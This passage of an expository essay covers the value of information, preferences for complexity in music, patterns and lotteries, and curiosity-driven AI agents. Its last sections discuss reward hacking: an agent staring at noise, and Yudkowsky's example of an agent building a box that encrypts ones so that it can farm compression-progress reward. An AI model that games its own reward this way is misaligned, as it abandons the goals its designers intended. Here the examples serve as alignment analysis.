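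The theorem therefore concerns the highest price that anyone in the group would pay, and individual investors may disagree with the ranking. Cabrales and colleagues seem to be wrong when they go further and claim, in discussing their example, that the signal corresponding to the Cedar tip is more valuable in every investment problem they consider. Suppose the only available bet is on whether Ash will win, at fair odds. This meets their conditions, but a gambler with logarithmic utility would gain 0.76 from the Ash tip and only 0.25 from the Cedar tip, because only the bits that bear on a bet she can make are worth anything to her. The ranking also depends on the prior, and Cabrales and colleagues prove that no index of this kind could avoid this.

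Even the choice of entropy depends on the rules of the market. In *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017) derive a different index for investors who can go into debt without limit. It gives an infinite value to any signal that always rules out at least one state. In a race with a million equally fast horses, a tip that names one loser at random removes about a millionth of a bit, while a tip that names the winner removes about 20 bits. Both tips have infinite value on this index, because an investor with unlimited credit can bet as much as she likes against a horse that can't win.

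### Are more options always better?

Every gain so far came from the agent being able to act differently. If only one action is available, the two terms in the formula are equal, so information has no value. The value of more options depends on information in much the same way.

Suppose Ana is booking a restaurant for next week. She is equally likely to want fish or steak that day, and her meal will be worth 10 to her if it suits her mood and 4 if it doesn't. A restaurant that serves only fish, or only steak, is worth 7 on average. One that serves both is worth 10, because she can wait to see what she feels like. If she had to order now, it would also be worth only 7.

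The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979. His theorem concerns somebody who can rank all menus made up from a finite set of options. It requires that adding options never makes a menu worse, and that if a group of options adds nothing to one menu, it adds nothing to any larger menu containing that one. Preferences meet these conditions exactly when one can represent them as if the person were unsure of her future tastes:

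V(M) = Σ_t max_{x in M} U(x, t)

Here M is the menu, t is a possible future taste, and U already includes the probability of each taste. The sum has the same form as the average in the value of information formula, with tastes in place of signals. An option adds value only if it would be the best on the menu for some future taste, so a dish that Ana would never order adds nothing.

More options can also do harm. Someone giving up smoking may prefer a shop without cigarettes, even though she could walk past them. A family that can pay a ransom is more attractive to kidnappers. In both cases the extra option makes the menu worse, which Kreps's conditions rule out.

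#### Counting the options

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked in 1990 how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, regardless of what anyone wants from them. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since none offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, doesn't change which offers more.

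The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by the number of options. For example, any two pairs must tie. The first axiom says that {a} ties with {c}, so adding b to both shows that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, so adding c shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and the same argument extends to larger menus. Measured in bits, a menu of n options would score log₂ n.

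Near-identical options are a problem for this ranking. It ranks a menu containing only a train ride to work equal to one containing only a trip in a blue car. If we add a red car to both menus, the third axiom implies that a traveller who can choose between two cars of different colours has as much freedom as one who can choose between a car and a train. Measures of diversity are meant to fix this by including how different the options are. Amartya Sen pressed a further objection, that three dreadful options count for as much as three wonderful ones. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms deliberately set preferences aside, so the ranking may still capture something about freedom, but it can't describe what a menu is worth to a person. Kreps's formula deals with both objections because it gives little or no weight to duplicates and bad options, but to use it we have to know what the person might want.

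### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure an agent's options in bits without knowing its goals. They called it empowerment, and it measures how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors will later register:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

A is the agent's sequence of actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The first entropy is high if many readings can occur. Subtracting the second removes the variation that the agent doesn't control. A screen of random static can show many patterns, but they add nothing to the viewer's empowerment if the viewer can't affect which one appears. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can bring about.

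One of their experiments put a simulated agent on a grid with a box. At each step, the agent could stay where it was or move one cell in any of four directions. If it could push the box and sense where the box was, its empowerment was higher near the box. If the box was fixed, its empowerment was lower there. We can check this by hand for an agent that looks two steps ahead:

| What is next to the agent | Distinguishable outcomes | Empowerment |
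|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| A box that it can't move | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| A box that it can push and sense | 16 | 4 bits |

The fixed box blocks its own cell and the one behind it. With the movable box, the agent can reach all 13 cells, and it can end up in three of them with the box either moved or unmoved. If the agent's sensors didn't register the box, it couldn't tell those extra outcomes apart, and its empowerment would fall back to 3.70 bits.

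This is a sensible rule of thumb for someone who doesn't yet know what she will want, but like counting the options on a menu, it ignores how good the options are. Suppose a thirsty traveller can go to a place where she can bring about any of sixteen futures, all without water, or to a place that leads to a single future with plenty of water. The dry place has 4 bits of empowerment and the other has none. Empowerment also doesn't measure how complex a state is. A prisoner chained in a richly decorated cathedral has very little empowerment, and the agent with the movable box has more than an agent on an empty grid mainly because it can choose where the box goes.

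### Paying not to know

Some people refuse information that could help them even when nobody else would react to it. In *Fantasy and Dread* (2017), Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered people tests for two types of herpes virus. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which people fear more, usually causes genital herpes. Of the participants, 5.2% gave up $10 to avoid the HSV-1 test, and 15.6% did so to avoid the HSV-2 test. The results could have helped them protect a partner, for example.

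Some participants paid to avoid a test. This is hardly evidence that people generally dislike information, since most didn't pay to avoid either one, but it does count against the claim that information serves whatever an agent wants. The Value of Information Theorem assumes that learning something affects an agent only through what she then does. But a state is a complete description, so having the virus and knowing it is a different state from having it and not knowing. Someone who would dread the result for years may reasonably rank not knowing higher, even if knowing would improve her decisions.

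Knowing can also be pleasant. In another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments, people paid to find out early whether they had won a lottery, and they were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. The news was worth zero under the formula for the value of information, because it couldn't change any decision.

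## Do people prefer more complex states?

Ana can prefer a simple world or an intricate one without violating decision theory, so we need evidence to learn which people prefer. Most people might prefer complexity, just as most people like sugar. Psychologists have looked for such a preference since the nineteenth century, mostly using pictures and melodies. More recently, economists have compared how people value simple and complicated lotteries.

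### Liking that rises and then falls

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people most like things of intermediate complexity. In his theory, more complex things are more arousing, and arousal is pleasant up to a point and unpleasant beyond it. A nursery rhyme soon bores an adult, a dense modern string quartet may exhaust her, and she most enjoys something in between. A graph of liking against complexity should therefore look like an upside-down U. Psychologists call this pattern the Wundt effect, after Wilhelm Wundt, who linked pleasure to moderate arousal in 1874.

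In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music* (2019), Gold, Pearce and colleagues measured a melody's complexity by its surprisal, which is higher when its notes are less probable given the notes before them. They estimated these probabilities with a computer model trained on 903 folk songs and chorales, then scored each new melody by the average surprisal of its notes, giving longer notes more weight. Forty-three people listened to 55 half-minute melodies on a synthesised flute and rated how much they liked each one from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded any melody that a listener recognised.

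Let z be a melody's surprisal, counted in standard deviations above the average for the set. The best-fitting curve was

liking = constant − 0.21z − 0.09z²

The curve is a very lopsided inverted U. It peaks at z = −0.21/(2 × 0.09), or about −1.2, so these listeners rated melodies highest when they were much more predictable than average. A melody two standard deviations above the average scores about 0.9 points below the peak, while one two standard deviations below the average scores less than 0.1 points below it. The curve predicts ratings only slightly better than a straight line, explaining 26.3% of the variation compared with 25.3%. Both figures include differences in how generously people rate.

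In a second experiment, Gold and colleagues played 12 of the melodies seven times each to 27 new listeners. This time the curve was symmetrical and peaked at the average surprisal. Repetition made people like the melodies less but didn't detectably change the curve's shape. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reports a third experiment, in which 24 people heard 50 of the original melodies in a brain scanner. Liking fell as surprisal rose, with no detectable bend. The three experiments therefore found three different shapes with much the same music. The results for entropy, which here measures how uncertain the model's prediction is before each note, were more consistent. Liking followed an inverted U in all three experiments, although the position of the peak again varied.

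How much people enjoy a surprise also depends on how uncertain they were beforehand. Cheung and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, used a model to calculate both uncertainty and surprise for 80,000 chords from American hit songs. The chords came from 745 songs, with the lyrics and melodies removed so that listeners wouldn't recognise them, according to the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song* (2019). Listeners gave high ratings to surprising chords when they had been confident of what was coming, and to unsurprising chords when they had been unsure. A chord that carries five bits can therefore be more pleasant in one passage than in another. The number of bits also depends on what the listener has heard before. Gold and colleagues excluded volunteers whose favourite genres included jazz or atonal music, because a model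 trained on folk songs and chorales would have given wrong estimates of what surprised them.

Estimates of how well the wider literature supports Berlyne differ. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies and classed 50 as compatible with the inverted U, five as mixed and two as incompatible. Gold and colleagues cite the same review but count only fifteen studies that found the curve. The counts probably differ because Chmiel and Schubert used a "segmented" model, in which a study where liking only rises, or only falls, can count as having covered one side of the curve. That is fair if the study used only simple pieces or only difficult ones. But Berlyne's theory doesn't predict where the peak will be, a weakness that *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings* points out. A supporter can therefore fit almost any result to the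 theory afterwards, except one in which people like both extremes better than the middle.

### People with opposite tastes

An average can also hide disagreement between people. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 computer-generated grey patterns of circles, squares, triangles or hexagons, each for one second. The participants rated how much they liked each pattern and, in a second round, how complex it was. The researchers also recorded the size of each compressed image file, a rough upper bound on the image's Kolmogorov complexity. File size had a correlation of 0.95 with the complexity ratings, so it seems to capture what people mean by "complex", at least for patterns of this kind.

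Average liking rose and then fell as the patterns became more complex (an inverted U). Güçlütürk and colleagues used an algorithm to group the participants by their liking ratings, and two groups fitted the data best. Twenty people liked the patterns less as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79), and ten liked them more (0.87). The groups hardly differed in how complex they found the patterns. A model with a separate straight line for each group predicted the ratings much better than a single curve for everybody.

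Güçlütürk and colleagues conclude that the inverted U can be an artefact of averaging people with opposite preferences. This goes slightly too far, because the average of a falling straight line and a rising one is another straight line, so liking must have followed a curve in at least one of the groups. The comparison of models also slightly favoured the two lines, because the algorithm had grouped people by the same ratings that the lines then had to predict. The disagreement between people still seems real, and Gold and colleagues found a milder version of it in music. In their first experiment, the fitted curve bent downwards for 31 of the 43 listeners but not for the other 12.

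The two groups agreed on which patterns were complex but ranked them in opposite orders of preference, as Ana and Ben did with the cup final. People therefore don't all share one preference ranking of the patterns based on complexity.

### Order divided by complexity, or multiplied by it

The American mathematician George David Birkhoff had tried to capture beauty in a formula long before these experiments. In his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933), he divided an object's order by its complexity:

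M = O/C

Birkhoff defined order and complexity separately for each kind of object, including polygons, vases, music and English poetry (Douchova, 2015). For a polygon, complexity is the number of different straight lines that contain its sides, which is four for a square. Order is the total of points for features such as symmetry. A square gets one point for vertical symmetry, one for balance, two for looking the same after a quarter turn and two for having horizontal and vertical sides. Its aesthetic measure, which is order divided by complexity, is therefore 6/4, or 1.5.

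The psychologist Hans Eysenck compared Birkhoff's predictions with people's ratings in 1941 and found rather low correlations. He came to prefer a formula that multiplies the two quantities:

M = O × C

An intricate polygon with the same order as the square, 6, but a complexity of 12 would score 0.5 on Birkhoff's formula, a third of the square's score, and 72 on Eysenck's, three times the square's 24. Birkhoff divides order by complexity, so greater complexity lowers the score unless order rises at least in proportion. Eysenck multiplies the two, so greater complexity raises the score, but an object with no order or no complexity scores zero.

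Eysenck's version can also produce Berlyne's curve. Suppose order and complexity both range from 0 to 1, and order falls by as much as complexity rises, so that O = 1 − C. The product is then C(1 − C), which rises from zero to a peak at C = 1/2 and falls back to zero. Birkhoff's ratio, (1 − C)/C, only falls as C rises. Multiplication also gives low scores to a million zeros, which have hardly any complexity, and to a million coin flips, which have no order. This resembles what Vidal and Delahaye want from organised complexity, but it doesn't show that people's tastes fit the formula. Van Geert and Wagemans, in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, review the research on pictures and find it diffuse and contradictory.

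### The man who counts blades of grass

The experiments so far concern half a minute of music or a second of looking at a pattern, but the philosopher John Rawls made a claim about whole lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed the Aristotelian Principle, that people enjoy using their abilities and "this enjoyment increases the more the capacity is realized, or the greater its complexity". By this principle, someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess, and someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic will generally prefer algebra.

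The complexity here is in the player's skill. English draughts and chess use the same board of 64 squares, and a full record of a chess game needn't be longer than one of a draughts game. The chess player enjoys making finer distinctions and combining more of them. The principle could therefore be true of everyone even if no one prefers states that take more bits to describe.

Rawls also thought that people stop pursuing greater complexity at some point. Skills get harder to learn as they become more complex, and talent is finite, so eventually the extra enjoyment no longer justifies the extra practice. Preference therefore peaks somewhat as it does in Berlyne's account, but because of the effort of learning rather than too much stimulation. A chess player might love to play like a grandmaster but not want to study openings for six hours a day.

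Rawls cited everyday experience and the behaviour of children and some higher animals as evidence, and he suggested that natural selection would have favoured creatures with this tendency. The generalisation seems fair, although many people who could read philosophy in the evening watch television instead. Rawls himself called it a tendency that other inclinations can override.

Rawls then imagined a man for whom it is false. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls accepted that this man's good is counting grass, or more exactly, a plan of life that gives counting grass an especially prominent place.

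This follows from Rawls's definition of a person's good as whatever that person's most rational plan of life would pursue. The most rational plan is the one he would choose after careful thought with full knowledge of the facts, including facts about himself. For most people, the Aristotelian Principle is one of those facts. A plan that never let an ordinary mathematician use her abilities would be bad for her because it would probably make her miserable. That reason doesn't apply to the grass counter. Rawls first considered other explanations for the man's behavior, such as a neurotic fear of company that leads him to count grass to avoid people. But if he really enjoys nothing else and nobody can change him, a plan full of algebra and friendship would give him nothing he wants.

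Some philosophers think the example counts against Rawls, because they believe the man is wasting his life regardless of what he enjoys. They would have to show that some activities are better for a person whether or not he wants them, which is close to the moral claim that Vidal and Delahaye make for complexity. Utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense doesn't require this, because it depends only on the man's preferences. Those preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and he ranks a freshly mown lawn highly.

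### Who would choose an interesting life?

If complexity matters to people over a lifetime, some should be willing to give up other good things for it. Oishi and Westgate (2021), in *A psychologically rich life*, argue that psychologists have paid too much attention to happiness and meaning and neglected a third kind of good life. A psychologically rich life has a variety of interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. A year abroad might make someone lonely and serve no great purpose, but still leave her glad she went.

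Many people included richness when they described their ideal life. The researchers also asked people in nine countries to choose just one kind of life, and Scientific American reports the results:

| Kind of life | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

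The total sample was 3,728 people, according to mindbodygreen's *What does it mean to have psychologically rich life*. In response to a second question, about 28% of 1,611 American adults said that undoing their biggest regret would have made their lives psychologically richer. The second figure is higher, but the question was different. A woman who regrets turning down a job in Brazil may think it would have made her life more interesting and still prefer a happy life to an interesting one.

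Forced choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Somebody who picks a happy life may think a rich one almost as good or worthless, and her answer in the table would be the same. To measure the difference, we would need something like Ramsey's lotteries. For instance, we could ask how high the chance of a happy life would have to be, with a dull life otherwise, for her to give up a certain rich life. The British Psychological Society notes that Oishi and Westgate don't claim that the three kinds of life are wholly independent or that there are no others.

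Psychological richness is also different from complexity. A tax inspector might handle thousands of different cases in a year, each requiring a long description, and find none of them interesting. "Interesting" and "perspective-changing" describe how experiences affect a person, and a simple event, such as seeing the sea for the first time, can be both.

### Complicated lotteries

The melodies, the chess games and the year abroad are all things that someone might enjoy, but economists who study complexity mostly mean how hard it is to work out what an offer is worth. A ticket to a festival with two hundred acts is a simple offer, even though the festival is complex. A lottery with sixteen cash prizes is harder to value, although every prize is just money. Someone can happily buy the ticket and refuse the lottery, so a dislike of complicated lotteries isn't evidence against a taste for complex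 music.

People seem to dislike complicated lotteries. In *Simplicity and Risk*, Puri (2025) measured risk premiums, the difference between a lottery's average payout and the certain sum a person would accept instead. If a lottery pays $10 on average and Ana would take $9 for certain, her risk premium is $1. Puri's 2022 preregistration describes online lotteries with 2, 4, 8 or 16 possible payouts, built so that their averages, spreads and similar statistics stayed about the same. The premiums rose with complexity, although ordinary risk aversion should have kept them about the same. The size of the effect varied with cognitive ability.

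Puri's theory subtracts a cost from expected utility:

V(L) = EU(L) − c(n)

Here n is the number of possible outcomes, and the cost c rises with n. Suppose Ana's utility is money and each outcome after the first lowers a lottery's value to her by £1. An even chance of £10 or £20 has an average of £15 and a value of £14. A new lottery adds 50p to each prize half the time, giving equal chances of £10, £10.50, £20 and £20.50. Its average is £15.25, but with four outcomes its value is only £12.25. Ana prefers the original, although the new lottery never pays less and sometimes pays more. Puri found that such choices, which economists call violations of dominance, became more common as complexity increased.

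Yang and Qiu (2005), in *A measure of risk and a decision-making model based on expected utility and entropy*, used entropy for the deduction instead. Apart from a rescaling of the expected utilities, their rule gives a lottery the value

V(L) = (1 − λ)·EU(L) − λ·H(L)

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much entropy counts. Sixteen equally likely outcomes have four bits of entropy and two have one bit, so more complicated lotteries again lose more. But entropy depends on the probabilities as well as on the number of outcomes. A lottery with one outcome at 99% and another at 1% has only 0.08 bits, so it loses far less than a coin toss, whereas Puri's rule makes the same deduction from both.

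Either rule makes a coin toss between two equally good states worse than both of them. Clara's dislike of entropy had the same result, which violates the independence axiom. Unlike Clara, these agents also care about what they get. Every certain state has zero entropy and exactly one outcome, so the deduction is the same for all of them and can't affect how the agents rank them. That ranking comes entirely from the agents' utilities, which the theorist has to supply separately.

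The size of people's aversion to complexity depends on how it is measured. *Complexity Aversion in Risky Choices and Valuations* (Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne, 2021) reports two experiments, one with a representative sample. The more outcomes a lottery had, the less likely people were to choose it over another, but the number of outcomes had a smaller effect when people valued lotteries one at a time. If complexity simply lowered a lottery's utility, the effect should have been the same in both tasks.

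### Do people dislike complexity or miscalculate?

People who pay less for a complicated lottery may prefer simple ones, or they may have trouble working out what the complicated one is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to isolate the second possibility by removing the risk. In one example, there are a hundred boxes, of which ten contain $25 each and ninety are empty. In the lottery, a participant gets the contents of one box picked at random. In what Oprea calls the mirror, she gets a hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which is always $2.50. The mirror looks as complicated as the lottery but involves no risk.

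People often value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. Economists call this probability weighting, and it is a central part of prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose under risk. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirrors, often just as strongly, even though a mirror has no probabilities to weight. He also found an apparent aversion to losses in mirrors where nobody could lose anything. People who showed the patterns in mirrors tended to show them in lotteries too. Klement's *Casting doubt on risk preferences* gives the number of participants as 673.

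Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong, and this group preferred a plainly worse option to a better one five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Banki and colleagues attributed the match between lotteries and mirrors to this group. Among the remaining quarter, the pattern in the mirrors disappeared at the median.

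In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the pattern survives in that quarter in the mean, and that the median summarises these data badly. The mean can show the pattern even when the median does not. If eight people value a $2.50 mirror correctly and two value it at $10, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4. But in that case most of the people who understood the task got it right and a minority made large mistakes, which is a weaker result than the original paper suggested.

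Oprea's position has some merit, because people who struggle with the instructions may be the same people who struggle with real lotteries, and dropping them could remove the effect one wants to study. But a participant who misread a mirror as a lottery would produce the same numbers as one who understood it and gave up on the arithmetic. Until an experiment separates the two, Oprea's evidence shows that some apparent attitudes to risk could be mistakes, but not how many. In his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, he denies that he wanted to replace prospect theory with complexity, and says his evidence concerns what the theory describes. Fudenberg and Puri, in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, find that a model with both probability weighting and a penalty for complexity predicts choices well, and conclude that both have important roles.

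Which explanation is right matters a good deal for utility. Suppose Puri's participants learned the average payout of each lottery and then stopped asking for an extra discount on the complicated ones. Complexity would then have made it harder for them to act on their preferences over states, without changing those preferences. If they still wanted the discount, they would have a real preference for simple lotteries. A theory of their choices would then need a term for complexity, but that term would apply to the lottery, and the utilities of the prizes would stay the same.

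## What does an agent do when information or complexity is its goal?

Since about 1990, computer scientists have designed agents whose utility is a quantity of information. These agents resemble Clara, the imaginary agent who cares only about complexity. The identity claim is true of them by construction, so we can ask what they would do.

### Surprisal as a goal

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that needs no teacher or rewards, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. He placed it halfway between the older ideas of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to those with short programs. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses such predictions to collect as much reward as it can, whereas Orseau's agent collects information.

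The agent starts with a list of possible worlds ν₁, ν₂, … and a weight wᵢ for each. Together these give a probability for any observations o that might follow its actions a:

ξ(o | a) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(o | a)

In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent's utility is −log₂ ξ(o | a), the surprisal of all its observations o given its actions a. The agent chooses actions that maximize its expected utility.

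Suppose a coin lies under one of four cups, each equally likely. The agent can lift a cup, or it can use a detector that shows whether the coin is under the left-hand pair. The detector's answer always has a surprisal of one bit. Lifting a cup gives two bits if the coin is there and 0.42 bits if it isn't, an average of 0.81. Over two moves, the agent gets two bits if it starts with the detector and an average of 1.5 if it starts with a cup. So it starts with the detector, and after two moves it knows where the coin is.

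Seeking surprisal works here because the worlds are deterministic. Each hypothesis predicts exactly what the agent will see, so an observation either refutes a hypothesis or is consistent with it. If the surviving hypotheses had a combined weight of 1/4, the surprisal is two bits, which also measures how far the agent has narrowed down the possibilities, so the agent learns something whenever it is surprised. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" among deterministic computable worlds, which means roughly that it eventually chooses as well, by its own standard, as an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

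Suppose the room also contains a television tuned to no station, so that each picture consists of a million random black and white dots. Every hypothesis about the coin gives each picture a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so one glance at the screen is worth a million bits. Finding the coin is worth only two, so the agent never turns to the cups. Orseau recognised this defect in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said the agent might treat noise as information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and granted that one could call this self-delusion.

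The trouble is that expected surprisal has two parts:

H(O) = I(O : W) + H(O | W)

O is the next observation and W is the true world. I(O : W) is how much the agent expects to learn from the observation about which world it is in. H(O | W) is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain even if the agent already knew the true world. It is zero in a deterministic world and the whole million bits for the television.

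With Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, Orseau then designed an agent that counts only the useful part. If wᵢ′ is the weight of world i after the observations, the new utility is the information gain:

Σ wᵢ′·log₂(wᵢ′/wᵢ)

For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The agent expects heads with a probability of 3/4, so the first toss has an expected surprisal of 0.81 bits. Half a bit of that is noise, because the coin has a 1/2 chance of being fair, and a fair toss has one bit of unpredictability. The other 0.31 bits are information about the coin. If the toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the new agent has nothing more to learn from tossing it. Orseau's original agent would keep tossing it, because each toss still has one bit of surprisal.

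Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids traps it couldn't escape. Orseau expected it to behave better even in deterministic worlds, because it wouldn't dwell on one source too long and might explore elsewhere before coming back.

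These agents could pursue their goals coherently, since each complete history of actions and observations gets a fixed score. But the score isn't a property of the things observed. Once the information-seeker has learned everything in a library, a second reading is worth nothing to it, although the books are as complex as before. An agent with different prior weights would also value the first reading differently.

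### The noisy television

No real machine can consider every computable world. A practical substitute is to train a neural network to predict what the agent will see next and reward the agent whenever the prediction is wrong. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains that this fails in the same way, because prediction error mixes uncertainty that learning can reduce with randomness that it can't. Researchers call this failure the noisy TV problem.

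In 2018, Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 video games and other simulated environments, with prediction error as the only reward. Many learned to play reasonably well without receiving the score. Dying in a game usually sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent can already predict, so it learns to stay alive. The researchers then put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal of the maze, although some still reached it after long training.

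Later that year, Burda's group published a method called random network distillation. The agent tries to predict the output of a second network, whose settings are random but fixed, for the current image. That output depends only on the current image, so chance events in the next moment no longer produce errors. The method did well at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent can play for a very long time before scoring. It helps less with a screen whose pictures never repeat, since each one is still new.

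Researchers have also tried counting how often an agent has met similar objects, and treating the rare ones as interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that when there are more possible objects than anyone could ever meet, the result depends entirely on how the designer groups them. A television showing static is endlessly novel at full resolution, where every picture is unique, but boring after the first few seconds at a resolution where all static is "grey fuzz". Zurek had to make the same kind of choice before he could assign a complexity to a gas.

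A more promising approach is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ, since a difference probably means the models could still learn something about the object. On pure static, they should all settle on the same average prediction, so the reward fades even though the predictions are still wrong. This reward approximates information gain and takes less compute than calculating it exactly.

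Other researchers ask a large language model which tasks look interesting, since its training data contain many human judgements of what is interesting. This has worked in practice, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber question how far it will generalise. A machine may learn nothing from a task that would be instructive for a person, because it learns differently and starts with different knowledge.

### Rewarding predictable states

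In 2019, Glen Berseth, Sergey Levine and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching unsurprising states instead of surprising ones. The agent fits a probability model to the states it has already been in and gets a reward of log P(s), the negative of the surprisal, for each new state s. In Tetris, it learned to clear rows without being told the score. Clearing rows keeps surprisal low because a board with few blocks looks much the same from one minute to the next, while a board that is filling up keeps taking new shapes.

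An agent that seeks surprise and an agent that avoids it can both learn to play video games, because playing badly can lead to the screens each agent avoids. The surprise-seeker avoids losing because a loss returns it to a familiar screen. The surprise-avoider learns to play Tetris well because a badly played game produces a series of unfamiliar screens. Competent play is therefore weak evidence about whether information is good or bad in itself.

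An agent that avoids surprise acts only where doing nothing would lead to change. In a quiet room it has no reason to move, which is the dark-room problem that active inference also has to answer. Orseau made a related point in his interview with MIRI about people who misunderstand knowledge-seeking as learning to predict every possible future. Their agent might jump into a trap where all its observations were the same, because it could then predict everything that would ever happen to it.

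### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has for decades defended a different goal, which is to make progress in compressing data. He argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) that data are interesting to an observer only temporarily, while she is learning to compress them better. He uses this to explain curiosity, beauty, science, art, music and jokes.

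Let h be everything the agent has observed up to time t + 1, and let C(p, h) be the number of bits it takes to encode h with the compression program p. If the agent replaces its old program p(t) with an improved one, p(t + 1), its reward is

r = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t + 1), h)

Both terms concern the same data, so an agent gets no reward merely for receiving a lot of bits. Of the four strings used earlier to compare measures of complexity, each a million bits long, the zeros take almost no bits to encode as soon as they arrive and the coin flips will always take a million, so neither leaves room for improvement. The digits of π look just as random as the coin flips to an agent that doesn't recognise them, but if it later discovers the rule, it can encode them in a few thousand bits, and its reward is nearly a million. The novel might give reward gradually, as the agent works out the spelling,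 then the grammar and then the habits of the characters.

This seems closer to what people find interesting than surprisal is, and the television no longer poses a problem. A report in The New Atlantis (2009) on a talk Schmidhuber gave that year describes two of his examples. A robot in a dark room is bored because its data are already fully compressible. A caricaturist gives pleasure by capturing a famous face in a few lines. The reporter wasn't convinced and offered a Jackson Pollock painting as a counterexample, arguing that even if simple fractal equations lie behind it, people marvel at the canvas and not at the equations.

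Schmidhuber has a fair answer, because he rewards the discovery of patterns, and a viewer needs the canvas to discover them. On his account, the canvas should lose its appeal once she has found all the patterns she will find. Some people do tire of paintings in this way, but others keep returning to the same one for decades.

Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows more clearly what it is trying to achieve. Apart from the size of the program it started with,

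total reward = cost of each piece of data when it arrived − cost of all the data at the end

An agent that understood everything from the start would therefore get no reward. An agent gets the most reward from a life full of data that at first seem to need as many bits as possible to encode but turn out to need few.

#### A box that encrypts ones

Science produces data of this kind, but slowly. Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *unforeseen maximum*, a reference page on AI alignment, he proposed it as the best and most moral utility function for an AI. In the question session, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something that would score much higher than science or art. He retells the exchange in MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*.

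The agent builds a box that secretly generates a random key of, say, 256 bits, uses it to encrypt a million ones, and displays the result. The agent can't tell the display from coin flips, so it has to store a million bits. The box then reveals the key, and the agent can replace the whole record with "a million ones, encrypted with this key". That takes perhaps a few thousand bits the first time, and only a few hundred from then on, because the agent already has the encryption program. Each round shortens the agent's record by nearly a million bits, and the box can repeat the process over and over.

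The box must choose the key itself, because an agent that knew the key in advance could compress the display on arrival and would make no progress.

Looks (the computer scientist Moshe Looks) examined a similar case, which he credits to Steve Rayhawk, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). A generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random, and the agent sees the seed only afterwards. Whether this earns anything depends on how the agent charges for running time. Looks considers three cases:

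- Running time is free. The agent can store the sequence as a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the first few bits. That program is short, so the sequence was cheap before the agent saw the seed, and the seed earns it nothing.
- The cost of a program grows with the logarithm of its running time. For a seed of n bits, the agent then pays about n + log n bits before it sees the seed and about n bits afterwards. With a seed of 256 bits it gains around eight bits.
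- The agent can't afford to try every seed. It has to store the whole sequence, and the trick works.

Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents with limited resources, so only the last case matters. Looks suggests weighting the data so that compressing the output of a random-number generator counts for nothing, while compressing books or pictures of faces counts for something. This removes the counterexample, but somebody has to supply the weights, which encode a judgement about what is worth understanding.

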